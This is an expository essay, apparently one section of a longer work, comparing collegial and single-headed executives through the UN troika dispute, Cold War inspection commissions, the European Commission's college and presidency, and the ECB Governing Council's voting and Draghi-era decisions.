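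Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, rejected the plan, saying it would "seriously undermine the integrity of the Secretariat", according to Papers Past's *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue*. Guinea's foreign minister supported the plan but promised to oppose any candidate, even an African or Asian one, who would play a part in the Cold War. The two sides' positions kept getting closer. TIME reported that Washington would accept five assistants if the head did not have to consult them, a requirement the magazine called "a vestigial veto".

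The compromise depended on finding someone both sides would accept. U Thant, Burma's ambassador, had attacked the troika as a way to weaken the UN. Frederick Boland of Ireland, who had turned the job down, took him to see the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko said that Moscow would not insist on the troika if the next Secretary-General came from outside the West. The Soviets then asked for a college of senior officials from the different blocs, and wanted the Security Council to agree on their names. Thant refused to take orders from any government. When France pressed him to appoint a particular official as his chief of staff, he replied that the French were free to veto his own appointment. In the end he could choose his own senior staff after consulting everyone, and in November 1961 the Assembly elected him unopposed as Acting Secretary-General.

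Thant named eight "principal advisers", from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria, the Soviet Union, the United Arab Republic and the United States. They met about once a month, but within a year he had quietly stopped calling the meetings. He lost nothing by this, because the advisers had no votes. In 1966 the Soviets asked for an advisory board as a condition of supporting him for another term. He refused and kept full control over his senior appointments.

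Thant's years in office are the best available test of Khrushchev's claim that any single head would serve the West, and they count against it. While Thant was in charge, UN troops ended Katanga's secession by force, as Lumumba had once wanted, and he criticised the American war in Vietnam openly enough to fall out with Washington. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev thought Thant was probably the best Secretary-General Moscow was likely to get. This one case shows that a single head need not serve one side, though it does not prove that officials can be neutral.

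### A troika for nuclear inspectors

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating in Geneva since October 1958 on a treaty to end nuclear tests. Two years later Nehru thought they had agreed on many basic issues and needed only a little more effort. The draft treaty provided for an international inspectorate that would operate monitoring stations and visit the sites of suspicious tremors. A commission of member states would oversee the inspectorate, and a single neutral administrator would run it.

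In March 1961 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, withdrew his government's consent to a single administrator. He asked for a council of three, one Western, one from the Soviet bloc and one neutral, who would all have to agree. TIME reported his explanation that the Soviets were "never again going to be caught with a neutral" as they had been at the UN. When Kennedy sought flexibility at the Vienna summit in June, Khrushchev told him the position was not negotiable.

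Western negotiators objected that a state under suspicion could obstruct the inquiry into itself. The same could happen in an AI body that the United States and China ran by consensus. The Soviets answered that inspections within an agreed yearly number would go ahead on request, without a vote. This met only part of the objection, because the council would still have hired the inspectors, run the stations and interpreted the readings, and each task offered a chance to delay.

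The talks stalled, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the conference broke up the following January. The demand for a troika certainly made agreement harder, but it was probably not the only reason the treaty failed. In the winter of 1962–63, after Moscow had dropped the idea, the two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviets offered three, and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors and nobody to direct them.

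### The three-member commissions in Vietnam and Laos

Bodies with a Western, a communist and a neutral member had existed since 1954, when the Geneva agreements ended France's war in Indochina. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia each had a commission to supervise the ceasefire, chaired by India with Canada and Poland as members. The commissioners were diplomats and officers who answered to their own governments. The commissions could investigate and report but not give orders, so they are only a partial test of a three-headed executive.

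In Vietnam the commission decided most matters by majority vote, but it needed unanimity on violations that might restart the war, such as one side's troops entering the other's zone. If members disagreed on such a case, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the Geneva conference.

The commission did well at first, when both sides wanted their armies separated. For 300 days it supervised the separation, while several hundred thousand civilians moved between North and South. The members split later, as the war returned. In June 1962 India and Canada reported that North Vietnam was sending men and arms to the South, and that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting American military aid. Poland dissented. In February 1965 India and Poland reported on American bombing of the North, and Canada added a statement that their report left out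 the North's part in the war. Neither report changed what the combatants did.

In both votes, Canada and Poland, which came from rival blocs, largely cancelled each other out, so India decided. Under majority rule, such a commission works much like a single neutral head who hears an advocate from each side. If the Soviets thought no neutral could be trusted, a majority vote gave them little more protection than a single administrator would have, which explains why they insisted on unanimity.

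They pressed for the same principle at the conference on Laos in 1961, where the Soviet delegate, Georgy Pushkin, described a troika to the American negotiator as "three beautiful horses" pulling a sled together. The 1962 agreement was a compromise. A majority of the commission could open an investigation, but all three members had to agree to any recommendation and to any finding that someone had broken the main provisions. Poland could therefore block such findings against the communist side, and Canada could block them against the other side.

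The result was poor, though the voting rule was only one cause. The Pathet Lao, the Laotian communist movement, kept the inspectors out of much of its territory. By the October 1962 deadline for foreign troops to leave, the checkpoints had counted about 40 North Vietnamese going home, out of several thousand the Americans believed were in the country. A commission that could decide by majority would still have had trouble seeing what was happening, but it could at least have reported that it was being denied access.

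### What was refused

The UN debate contained several plans besides the original troika, and they differ in ways that matter for other executives.

| Plan | Who has the final say | Whom the others stand for | Veto | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's troika, September 1960 | Three people together | The Western, socialist and neutral blocs | One for each member | The West and most neutral states opposed it |
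| Three deputies, June 1961 (experts from Ghana, India and the United Arab Republic) | The Secretary-General | The "main political trends" | None | Hammarskjöld refused it |
| One head and three deputies, October 1961 (Soviet Union) | The head, after seeking agreement on major questions | Officials from the United States, the Soviet Union and Asia or Africa | Moscow denied any; Washington suspected one | The United States refused it |
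| U Thant's eight advisers, December 1961 | The Secretary-General | Nobody formally, though their nationalities balanced | None | Thant let it lapse within a year |

The veto did most to discredit the troika. TIME found that surprisingly few neutral states supported the plan, because they had seen what the Soviet veto could do and feared that another veto would paralyse the bodies they relied on. But Hammarskjöld also refused the second plan, which contained no veto, because each deputy would have represented a bloc. He thought divided loyalty would damage the executive even if the deputies could not outvote or block its head.

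Nobody in 1960 or 1961 seems to have proposed an executive of several people who were independent of every bloc and would decide by majority. The closest proposal was an earlier Soviet suggestion that three serving UN officials, Ralph Bunche of the United States, Georgy Arkadev of the Soviet Union and Chakravarthi Narasimhan of India, should temporarily run the Secretariat together. Although all three already had a duty to take no instructions from governments, Moscow had picked them to match the blocs.

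Governments had come closer to rejecting a collegial executive as such in 1945, when they drafted the Charter in San Francisco. Hammarskjöld said at Oxford that they "squarely rejected" a cabinet system in which several people would share the Secretary-General's administrative and political work. They also turned down a proposal for deputies whom member states would appoint in the same way as the Secretary-General. Opponents said such deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them, so nobody would be clearly responsible for the whole. This was Hamilton's objection, and in 1945 it was again a prediction, because the League had also had a single head and its record could not test the objection. The objection is strongest against deputies whom governments appoint alongside a head who cannot dismiss them, and weaker against a college that one parliament approves, and can dismiss, as a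 whole.

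## How does the European Commission share power between its members and its president?

The European Commission is a college of that kind. It has 27 members, including a president whose powers have grown greatly since the Commission began work in 1958. It proposes almost all EU laws, enforces the competition rules and manages most of the EU budget, with a staff of about 32,000.

### How the college works

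Each member state has one commissioner. After a European election, the heads of government propose a president, whom the European Parliament elects. The governments then nominate candidates for the other posts, and the president-elect must agree to the list. Parliament questions each candidate but votes on the Commission as a whole. Commissioners promise before the EU's Court of Justice to respect the treaties' ban on taking instructions from governments.

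The Treaty of Lisbon, in force since 2009, would have cut the college of commissioners to two-thirds of the number of member states, which today would mean 18 members. Calliess (2024) explains in *The Internal Organisation of the European Commission* that after Irish voters initially rejected the treaty, governments kept one commissioner per state to avoid a second refusal. Calliess, a law professor who worked as a legal adviser in the president's own think tank from 2015 to 2018, doubts that 27 people can each have a separate portfolio without the Commission's policies becoming incoherent.

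Under Article 250 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the Commission decides by a majority of its members, so a proposal needs 14 of 27 votes. The president has one vote and no veto. Because a majority of all members is required, not just of those present, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The quorum is also 14, and if only 14 commissioners attend, all of them must support a proposal for it to pass.

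Once the Commission makes a decision, every commissioner has to defend it in public, including those who opposed it. Parliament can't dismiss an individual commissioner. Under Article 234 TFEU and Article 17(8) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), it can only censure the whole college, which must then resign. This protects individual commissioners from governments or parties that want to remove them, but it also means that the other 26 can lose their posts over what one has done.

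### What the Court has required

In the mid-1980s the Dutch chemicals company Akzo challenged an order to submit to an inspection, because the commissioner for competition had issued it alone in the college's name. The Court upheld the order in 1986 (case 5/85). It held that under the principle of collegiality commissioners take part equally in decisions, deliberate on them together and share political responsibility for them. But because the Commission had too many decisions for all members to discuss each one, the college could authorise one member to take measures of management or administration, as long as it kept decisions of principle for itself. The Court counted the inspection order as management because an inspection only prepares a case.

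The limits became clearer in 1994, in a case that BASF and other plastics producers had brought after the Commission fined them in 1988 for running a cartel (C-137/92 P). The college had approved the decision in English, French and German and left the competition commissioner to adopt the Dutch and Italian versions. The reasoning had also changed after the college met. The Court held that the college must adopt the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome, and that officials may then correct only spelling and grammar. It annulled the fines because the president and the secretary-general, the Commission's most senior official, had not signed an authentic text as the rules required. Without one, nobody could check that the companies had received the decision as the college had adopted it. The college adopted the fines again six weeks later.

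The Court can therefore check who adopted which text, and companies facing large fines have a strong incentive to ask it to. It has much less scope to judge whether the 27 commissioners seriously discussed a proposal before approving it.

### Four routes to a decision

The European Commission's current rules of procedure, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), repeat the Court's definition of collegiality almost word for word and provide four ways to adopt a decision.

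| Route | Who decides | What it is for | How the other commissioners can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | The college, usually once a week | Politically sensitive or important matters | Any member can ask for a vote |
| Written procedure | The college, without meeting; a draft passes when its deadline expires | Drafts that the departments consulted have already accepted | Any member can ask to suspend the procedure, or ask the president to put the draft on a meeting's agenda |
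| Empowerment | One commissioner, in the college's name | Routine management, or finishing a measure whose substance the college has settled | The college can give instructions or take the power back |
| Delegation | A senior official, in the college's name | Routine management | The college can give instructions or take the power back |

The Commission adopts the great majority of its acts outside its weekly meeting. In the written procedure, commissioners who do not object by the deadline are treated as consenting. They normally have at least five working days, but the president can authorise a deadline of three days or less in urgent cases. For the surveillance of national budgets and economic policies, the president can also refuse a request to suspend the procedure if the reasons seem unfounded.

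Commissioners' aides also settle much before the college meets. Each commissioner has a small personal staff called a cabinet, and the heads of these cabinets meet every week, chaired by the secretary-general. In principle, nobody may reopen a point the heads have agreed on, and the college can then adopt the text without debate.

The president has most of the control over the agenda. The president sets the agenda of every meeting, and the college of commissioners can discuss other items only if the president proposes them. A commissioner who wants an item on the agenda has to ask nine working days ahead and explain how it fits the president's political guidelines. Any commissioner can demand a vote, but the president decides whether the college votes on the original draft or an amended one. The minutes that record votes are classified, so Mill's complaint about boards that vote in secret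 applies here.

### The resignation of 1999

The Commission had a weak president for its first four decades. This mattered in 1999 because the president, Jacques Santer of Luxembourg, could not dismiss a commissioner.

In December 1998 Parliament refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996. Around the same time Paul van Buitenen, an auditor inside the Commission, gave MEPs documents about fraud and favouritism. Much of the anger was directed at Édith Cresson, the French commissioner for research, who had arranged a post as scientific adviser for a dentist friend. She refused to resign. Parliament could only censure the Commission as a whole, and a motion to do so failed on 14 January 1999 by 232 votes to 293, with 27 abstentions.

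Parliament and the Commission then agreed to let five independent experts investigate. They reported on 15 March that no commissioner had made money from the frauds, but that Cresson had shown favouritism and that other members had lost control of their departments. They wrote that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility". By that night it was clear that a new censure motion would pass, and all 20 commissioners resigned.

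This was close to what Hamilton had predicted, since each member of the group had been able to blame somebody else. But it also counts against him, because the public did get rid of the people in charge. Collective responsibility gave the other 19 a reason to press Cresson to resign, but no power to make her. Four of the 20 returned in the next college, so the governments did not think that all of them were equally to blame.

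### How the president gained power

Under the original treaties, the president had little say in choosing the other commissioners and could not reshuffle or dismiss them. In *Managing the House*, a study of how presidents came to control what the Commission produces, Kassim, Connolly and colleagues describe its old work programme as little more than its departments' combined wish lists. Among the early presidents, they consider only Walter Hallstein and Jacques Delors to have been more than first among equals, and they attribute this to exceptional circumstances.

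Three treaties changed the office:

- The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from May 1999, put the Commission under the president's "political guidance".
- The Treaty of Nice, in force from 2003, let the president allocate and reshuffle portfolios. It also let the president require a commissioner to resign, if the college approved. Romano Prodi, who took over after the 1999 resignation, had already made his commissioners promise to go if he asked.
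- The Treaty of Lisbon removed the need for the college's approval. The one exception is the EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, for whom the treaty has a special procedure.

No president has formally used the power to dismiss a commissioner. In *La Commission, c'est moi?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the EU lawyer John Cotter nevertheless calls it the "invisible hand" behind the president's rise. The threat of dismissal was in the background when John Dalli left in 2012 over contacts with the tobacco industry, and when Phil Hogan left in 2020 after attending a dinner in Ireland during the pandemic. In both cases only one commissioner left and the rest of the college stayed, which was impossible in 1999.

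The drawback is that commissioners depend on the president, whom they are supposed to be able to outvote. Under the 2024 rules, they work "in complete independence, under the authority of the President", an odd phrase that reflects this conflict.

### Barroso and Juncker

José Manuel Barroso of Portugal, president from 2004 to 2014, was the first to make full use of the new powers. He thought the public saw the Commission as a bureaucracy that regulated too much, and that only a strong president could make it propose fewer laws. He turned the Secretariat-General, which had managed procedure for the whole college, into the president's own department. It could then hold back drafts that did not fit his priorities.

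Kassim and colleagues tracked the effects using surveys of 1,901 officials in 2008–09 and 5,545 in 2014, several hundred interviews, and a database of EU legislation from 1996 to 2014. Prodi put his own name to 16 initiatives (1.5% of the total). Barroso put his to 101 in his first term (10.3%) and 35 in his second (6%).

Those percentages imply that the Commission adopted about 1,070 initiatives under Prodi, 980 in Barroso's first term and 580 in his second. Proposals fell in nearly every policy area, except economic and financial affairs in the second term, when the euro crisis kept the Commission busy. Barroso also withdrew 68 pending proposals in one early screening and another 10 in 2007.

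The timing weakens the case that the president caused the fall. Barroso took control of the Secretariat-General in his first term, when output fell by only about 8%. It fell by about 40% in his second, when the crisis took up everybody's time. One senior official told the researchers there had been "no time to look at legislation". Kassim and colleagues accept that other causes contributed, including more cautious governments.

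Better evidence comes from Jean-Claude Juncker of Luxembourg, who succeeded Barroso in 2014. His first work programme deliberately contained just 23 new initiatives and listed 80 pending ones for withdrawal. He created seven vice-presidents, most of whom led teams of commissioners, and new proposals needed the vice-presidents' support to go further. He also abolished the "catalogue", which commissioners had used to bypass the usual process for adding projects to the work programme. Calliess notes that Juncker did all this without changing the rules of procedure.

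The political scientist Jarle Trondal, however, studied staff in the trade department and found in 2011 that hierarchy was strong around the president but barely changed how the department worked. Kassim and colleagues reply that the president decides which projects start. Both can be right, since a president can control which projects start without controlling how officials work on each one.

Under Barroso, the college's meetings became shorter, and it voted twice in ten years. He settled disagreements in private with the commissioners concerned. He was the only person in all these talks, so no one else knew everything that was discussed. All eight commissioners the researchers asked in 2014 described the college as presidential rather than collegial.

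They did not all mind. One found collective discussion among 28 people "boring", and another said the Commission worked well. But others wanted more debate on important questions. One said commissioners probably did not hear about an initiative unless it was controversial, which was awkward when people asked them about it. Another said that by the time commissioners got involved, somebody had already made many small decisions, and nobody knew who or where. These are only a few people's impressions, but they came from inside the college, and some were against the speakers' interest, since few politicians like to admit that they were not consulted.

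### Von der Leyen's second college

Ursula von der Leyen of Germany, president since 2019, began her second term on 1 December 2024. Six executive vice-presidents, including the High Representative, and 20 other commissioners serve under her. The executive vice-presidents have their own portfolios and coordinate the work of other commissioners. Many portfolios overlap, so several commissioners often share one subject and von der Leyen can settle disputes between them.

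The law professor Alberto Alemanno argued in September 2024 that this structure turned commissioners into advisers to the president, although the treaties require them to decide independently. Cotter agrees that power is moving to the president but does not think the treaties forbid it. He thinks majority voting and censure of the whole Commission support a collegial reading of the treaties. The president's powers support a presidential reading, because the president is elected before the college exists, has to agree to its members and can then reorganise it or dismiss them. Cotter concludes that the treaties allow both versions and that the choice between them will be political.

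In September 2024, before the new college was complete, the French commissioner, Thierry Breton, resigned. He wrote in his letter that von der Leyen had asked France to withdraw his name for the next term and had offered it a more influential portfolio in exchange. France named somebody else. Earlier that year, Breton had been one of four commissioners who questioned her choice of Markus Pieper, a German MEP from her own party, as envoy for small businesses. Pieper gave up the post before he started, so open dissent from a few members, with Parliament's support, could still make a president back down. None of the four commissioners returned for the next term, though age or a change of government at home is enough to explain the other three cases.

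The best-known complaint about von der Leyen's way of working concerns text messages. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that she had exchanged messages with Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, while the EU was negotiating to buy the company's Covid-19 vaccine. When a *Times* journalist asked to see the messages, the Commission answered that it did not have them. On 14 May 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled that refusal. The judges held that the Commission had to explain credibly why it could not find the messages. The Commission had not made clear whether somebody had deleted them or whether von der Leyen had changed her phone.

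The ruling concerned public access to documents, and the judges did not consider whether von der Leyen had bypassed her colleagues. It is still relevant to the college because commissioners can vote on a contract but cannot deliberate on its negotiation if one person conducts it by phone and no record can be found.

### The censure votes of 2025–26

The messages were the main accusation in the first censure motion against the new college, according to Polskie Radio's *EU lawmakers reject no-confidence motion against von der Leyen* (2025). Ten per cent of MEPs, currently 72, can table such a motion. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and at least 361 votes when all 720 seats are filled.

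Parliament has voted four times on motions to censure von der Leyen's Commission, and all four failed. The European Parliament reported the July 2025 result in *MEPs reject motion of censure against the European Commission* and the two October results in *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*. EUobserver reported the latest in *Fourth bid to censure von der Leyen in European Parliament fails* (2026).

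| Date | Who brought the motion | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes for, without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | Mostly far-right MEPs, with Poland's Law and Justice party | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| 9 October 2025 | Patriots for Europe | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| 9 October 2025 | The Left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| 22 January 2026 | Mostly right-wing and far-right MEPs | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

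None of the censure motions against von der Leyen's second college came near the 44% that the failed motion against Santer's college won two months before that college resigned. SIEPS's *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a Swedish study of voting in Parliament, reports that MEPs had approved von der Leyen's college by 370 to 282, with 36 abstentions. On each motion, at least 100 of the MEPs who had opposed its appointment did not vote to remove it.

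The motions failed partly because many centrist and Green MEPs did not want to support motions from the far right. Another reason was the disruption of dismissing the whole college at once. EUobserver quotes the Irish liberal Billy Kelleher asking "who will negotiate with president Trump on behalf of us all?" if von der Leyen went. Parliament has never passed a motion of censure, but the college resigned in 1999 because it was certain to lose one.

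The main groups have so far stayed united. In January 2026, 159 of the 164 participating members of von der Leyen's centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP), voted against the motion of censure, as did 98 of the 100 Socialists (HowTheyVote.eu, *Motion of censure on the Commission*, 2026).

The Socialists' opposition to censure may be weakening. Vedomosti's *Rapporteur* (2026), which relays a newsletter of that name, reported that in October 2026 Socialists were considering whether to support or table a censure motion because the EPP had repeatedly voted with the far right. Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Socialists and the liberals of Renew had broken off talks on working with the EPP. But even if all 98 Socialists who opposed the January motion had supported it, it would have failed by 292 votes to 263, so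 a president who keeps the loyalty of her own party and a few others is very hard to remove.

### A workable college or an empty one?

Defenders of the strong presidency can point to the size of the college, which grew from 20 members in 1999 to 25 five years later. Barroso thought that only presidential leadership could hold such a group together. Cotter also argues, much as Hamilton did, that the president can hold commissioners to account and that the public can more easily see who is responsible. The defenders' best evidence is that commissioners no longer run their departments as separate domains and that Juncker could cut the work programme at will. It is harder to establish whether the proposals also became better, since the output figures show only how many there were.

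The two votes in ten years that critics point to are ambiguous on their own, because a president who knows that 14 colleagues could reject a proposal may bargain until they no longer want to. The promotion of Martin Selmayr, Juncker's chief of staff, is harder to explain that way. In February 2018 the college made him deputy secretary-general and then secretary-general in a single meeting. The promotion was not on the agenda sent to commissioners, and nobody objected. The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, later found maladministration and held the whole college responsible. At that meeting, the 27 other members had equal votes but did no more to check the president than deputies would have.

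The critics are therefore largely right about discussion, though the college has become easier to run, as the defenders say. In Blinder's terms, the Commission has moved towards the autocratically collegial type and lost much of the benefit of 27 independent judgements.

The Commission has not reached personal domination as defined earlier. Fourteen commissioners can still reject anything that comes to a vote, any single commissioner can suspend most written procedures, and Parliament can dismiss the college. The commissioners cannot dismiss the president themselves. Under Article 247 TFEU, they can only ask the Court to retire a member for serious misconduct. The president can dismiss nearly all of them without giving a reason, so a commissioner who leads a revolt risks their job.

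The Treaty of Nice had dealt with this better by requiring the president to get the college's approval before removing a member. Under that rule, a president could have removed Cresson, whom few colleagues would have defended, but would have found it much harder to remove a commissioner for disagreeing. The rule was in force for just under seven years and no president formally used it, so how it would have worked in a real dispute is unknown.

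## How much can the European Central Bank's president do without the Governing Council?

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. Like the Commission, it has a college that decides by majority and is chaired by a president. But the ECB's president cannot dismiss the other members, and several of them have publicly opposed a president and kept their posts.

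### Votes and terms

Under the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), the ECB has two main decision-making bodies. The Executive Board consists of the president, the vice-president and four others, all full-time. The Governing Council consists of those six and the governors of the euro countries' national central banks. The Council decides most matters by a simple majority of the members entitled to vote, with one vote each, and the president breaks ties. No member of either body may take instructions from a government or an EU institution.

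When the Governing Council decides on the ECB's capital or how to share out its profits and losses, each governor's vote is weighted by their national central bank's share of the capital. The votes of the Executive Board, including the president's, have no weight. If the decision needs a qualified majority, its supporters must hold at least two-thirds of the capital and make up at least half of the shareholders, which are the national central banks.

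The EU's heads of state and government appoint Board members for eight years and cannot reappoint them, so members don't need to please those leaders to win another term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member early, at the request of the Governing Council or the Board, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Governors have terms of at least five years. A member state can remove its governor on the same two grounds, but the governor or the Governing Council can challenge the removal in the Court.

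That protection has had one serious test, in February 2018, when Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his post while it investigated him for bribery. He and the ECB both challenged the ban at the Court, which annulled it a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. The rule that stops governments from removing inconvenient governors thus let him serve out his term, and in 2023 a Latvian trial court convicted him of bribery.

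### Who votes in a given month

Until 2015 every governor could vote at every meeting. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014) explains that votes began to rotate when Lithuania became the 19th euro country, so that a growing Council could still act. The six Board members always vote, and the governors share 15 votes. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) reports that since Bulgaria joined the euro on 1 January 2026, the governors of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have shared four of these votes, and the other 16 governors have shared 11. Governors in the first group therefore vote in 80% of months, and those in the second in about 69%.

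De la Rubia and Müller (2026), in *ECB Watcher*, list who could vote in February 2026. The Dutch governor had no vote in the first group, and the governors of Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, Ireland and Finland had none in the second. That left 15 governors' votes and six Board votes. With all 21 cast, a proposal would have needed 11, so a president backed by the whole Board would have needed five governors as well. But only 20 people could vote, because Slovenia had no confirmed governor and its acting governor had no voting rights. A 10–10 tie was therefore possible, and the president could have broken it.

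The president cannot arrange for critics to lose their votes before an important meeting, because a fixed rotation determines which governors go without a vote. Each group follows the alphabetical order of the countries' names in their own languages, from a starting point that was chosen at random. Under an ECB amendment to the rules of procedure, one vote in the first group changes hands each month. In the second group, the number of votes that change hands is the number of governors minus the number of votes minus two, which is now 16 − 11 − 2, or three.

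The rotation of voting rights can still, by chance, leave several critics without a vote at the same meeting. Before the September 2023 meeting, investingLive's *A little food for thought ahead of the ECB decision later* (2023) noted that the governors of Germany, Estonia, Belgium and Ireland, who all leaned towards higher rates, would have no vote that day. The Council raised rates anyway, by what Christine Lagarde, the president, called a solid majority. Governors without a vote still attend and speak, which may explain why the rotation made so little difference.

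The rotation also gives the Board more weight, with six of the Council's 27 seats (22%) but six of its 21 votes (29%). If one more country adopts the euro, the governors will divide into three groups, and the six in the last group will share three votes.

### Who prepares the decision

The Governing Council sets interest rates and issues guidelines. The Executive Board carries them out, instructs the national central banks and manages daily business. It also prepares the Council's meetings, and most of the president's influence over the Council comes from this task.

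Under the ECB's 2004 rules of procedure (available on EUR-Lex and since amended), the Executive Board drafts the Governing Council's agenda and sends it out with the documents at least eight days before the meeting, except in emergencies. Expert committees with members from the national central banks report to the Council through the Board, and an ECB official normally chairs them. The Board chooses all the ECB's staff. It also decides which of its members supervises which department, but not against the president's vote. Governors thus usually debate a proposal, a forecast and a set of options written by the president, the rest of the Board or their staff.

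In *Monetary Policy by Committee*, the economists Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010) distinguish four ways a committee could turn its members' views into a decision. To see how they differ, suppose a committee's five members want interest rates of 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%, and the chair is the one who wants 1%. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to their preferred rate.

| Model | How the committee decides | Result if the rate is now 3% | Result if the rate is now 2.2% |
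|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Any member can propose any rate | 2% | 2% |
| Agenda-setting | Only the chair proposes, and a majority accepts or refuses | Just above 1% | Just above 1.8% |
| Dictator | The chair decides alone | 1% | 1% |
| Consensus | Each step needs four of the five votes | 2.5% | No change |

Under agenda-setting, the chair needs the vote of the member who wants 2%. If the rate is now 3%, this member will accept a cut to 1.1%, because 1.1% is closer to 2% than 3% is. The chair gets almost everything it wants, although the committee could vote the proposal down. If the rate is already 2.2%, the same member accepts nothing below 1.8%. So a chair who controls proposals gains most when the present situation is bad for everyone, as in a crisis.

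The ECB's rules keep the president from fully controlling the agenda. Any member of the Governing Council can propose adding an item, and the president has to call a vote if a single member asks for one. Three members can make the president convene a meeting, stop a decision from being made in writing, or have an item removed from the agenda if its documents arrived late. A European commissioner, by contrast, can add an item only through the Commission's president.

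A governor needs a worked-out alternative to use these rights, and in an emergency there may be no time to prepare one. On 18 March 2020, as the pandemic reached Europe, the Council approved €750 billion of bond purchases in an evening conference call, six days after its regular meeting. That was fast for a body of 25 people, and a decision made that quickly depends heavily on who has a proposal ready when the call begins.

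Advice may also be worse when a single hierarchy prepares it. In a theoretical model by Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011), a central bank's staff gives better advice in a flat organisation than in a hierarchical one.

### Draghi's promise in London

In July 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy might have to give up the euro, and Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. On 26 July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told an investment conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate, and that this would be enough.

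The Governing Council had not agreed to Draghi's promise before he made it. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, later recalled Draghi telling him that the gloom of the bankers in the room had alarmed him and that he had added the words off the cuff. By Geithner's account, Draghi did not yet have a plan for keeping the promise. The obvious way to keep it was to buy the bonds of governments in trouble, and the day after Draghi spoke, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, repeated that it opposed this. The Statute makes the president the bank's external representative, so Draghi could speak for it, but only the Council could approve the purchases.

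The Governing Council met on 2 August and announced that it might buy bonds and would work out the details over the following weeks. Draghi, unusually, told reporters that the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, had reservations. Spain's borrowing cost climbed back above 7% that day, so Draghi's promise and the Council's statement of intent were not enough to calm investors.

On 6 September the Council adopted the programme, Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB could buy bonds with one to three years left to run, in amounts it did not limit in advance, but only from countries that had accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. Draghi said there had been one dissenting view but did not say whose. The Bundesbank indicated that it was Weidmann's by publishing his view that the purchases were tantamount to financing governments by printing money. Spain's borrowing cost fell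 below 6% within days, and the ECB has never bought a bond under the programme.

Formally, Draghi did not make the decision alone. All 17 governors could vote at the time, the Council had 22 members in office, and 12 of them could have refused. The conditions attached to the purchases also met part of the German objection, which suggests real bargaining in August. But Draghi's speech had, in the terms of the table, made the present position worse for everyone who might vote no. They could no longer return to the situation of 25 July. A refusal would have shown that the president's promise was empty and would probably have set off a panic.

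We can't tell from the lopsided result whether most members had wanted such a programme all along or felt they had no choice. I don't think it shows that the president dominated the Council, because the Council kept the power to refuse and investors plainly waited for its decision. But it does show that a president can commit a governing body's reputation before its members have met.

Weidmann lost the vote but remained president of the Bundesbank. In June 2013 he argued against the bond-buying programme before Germany's Constitutional Court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2015.

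### The package of September 2019

Seven years later there was no emergency, and the opposition was much larger. In June 2019 Draghi used a milder version of the London method. He said in a speech at Sintra, in Portugal, that the ECB would need to provide more stimulus if inflation did not improve. Investors began to count on that stimulus, so borrowing costs would have risen if the Council had done nothing.

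On 12 September the Council cut the rate it pays banks on deposits from −0.4% to −0.5%. It also restarted bond purchases at €20 billion a month, with no end date. Draghi's term had seven weeks left, so the package would bind his successor. He acknowledged disagreement over the purchases but said the majority was so clear that no vote was needed.

Klaas Knot, the Dutch governor, published a statement the next day calling the package disproportionate to economic conditions. Weidmann told the newspaper *Bild* that the Council had gone too far, and Robert Holzmann of Austria said the decision might have been a mistake. Press reports said the French and Estonian governors and two Board members, Benoît Cœuré and Sabine Lautenschläger, also opposed new purchases. These seven of the 25 members included the governors of countries that together produce more than half of the euro area's output. The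 *Financial Times* reported that the Council's own expert committee on monetary policy had advised against the purchases.

Each member has one vote, so a governor's influence does not grow with the size of their country's economy, and these seven could be outvoted. Any of them could have demanded a formal vote, but apparently none did, probably because they knew they lacked the votes. The president was determined, but he seems to have had a majority behind him. The public had to take his word for the size of that majority, though, and Mill's complaint about secret votes applies to the ECB as much as to the Commission.

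### What the record of decisions shows

Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested their models on the interest-rate decisions of five central banks: the ECB, the Bank of Canada, the Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank and the US Federal Reserve. In the dictator model, the rate changes whenever the dictator's view does, while a committee that needs consensus often leaves the rate alone and, when it does act, changes it by less than the median member would like. In the working-paper version, *Monetary Policy by Committee* (2008), they found that the consensus model fitted best for all five banks, although the banks' formal rules differ. They concluded that committees share unwritten rules that lead to much the same decisions.

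This agrees with Blinder's view of the ECB's Council as genuinely collegial, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The data cover interest rates, not the discussions behind them, so a president who persuaded doubtful governors before each meeting would produce the same record as a group that really agreed. The study also came out before 2012, so it cannot cover the decisions in which the ECB's president took the largest risks.

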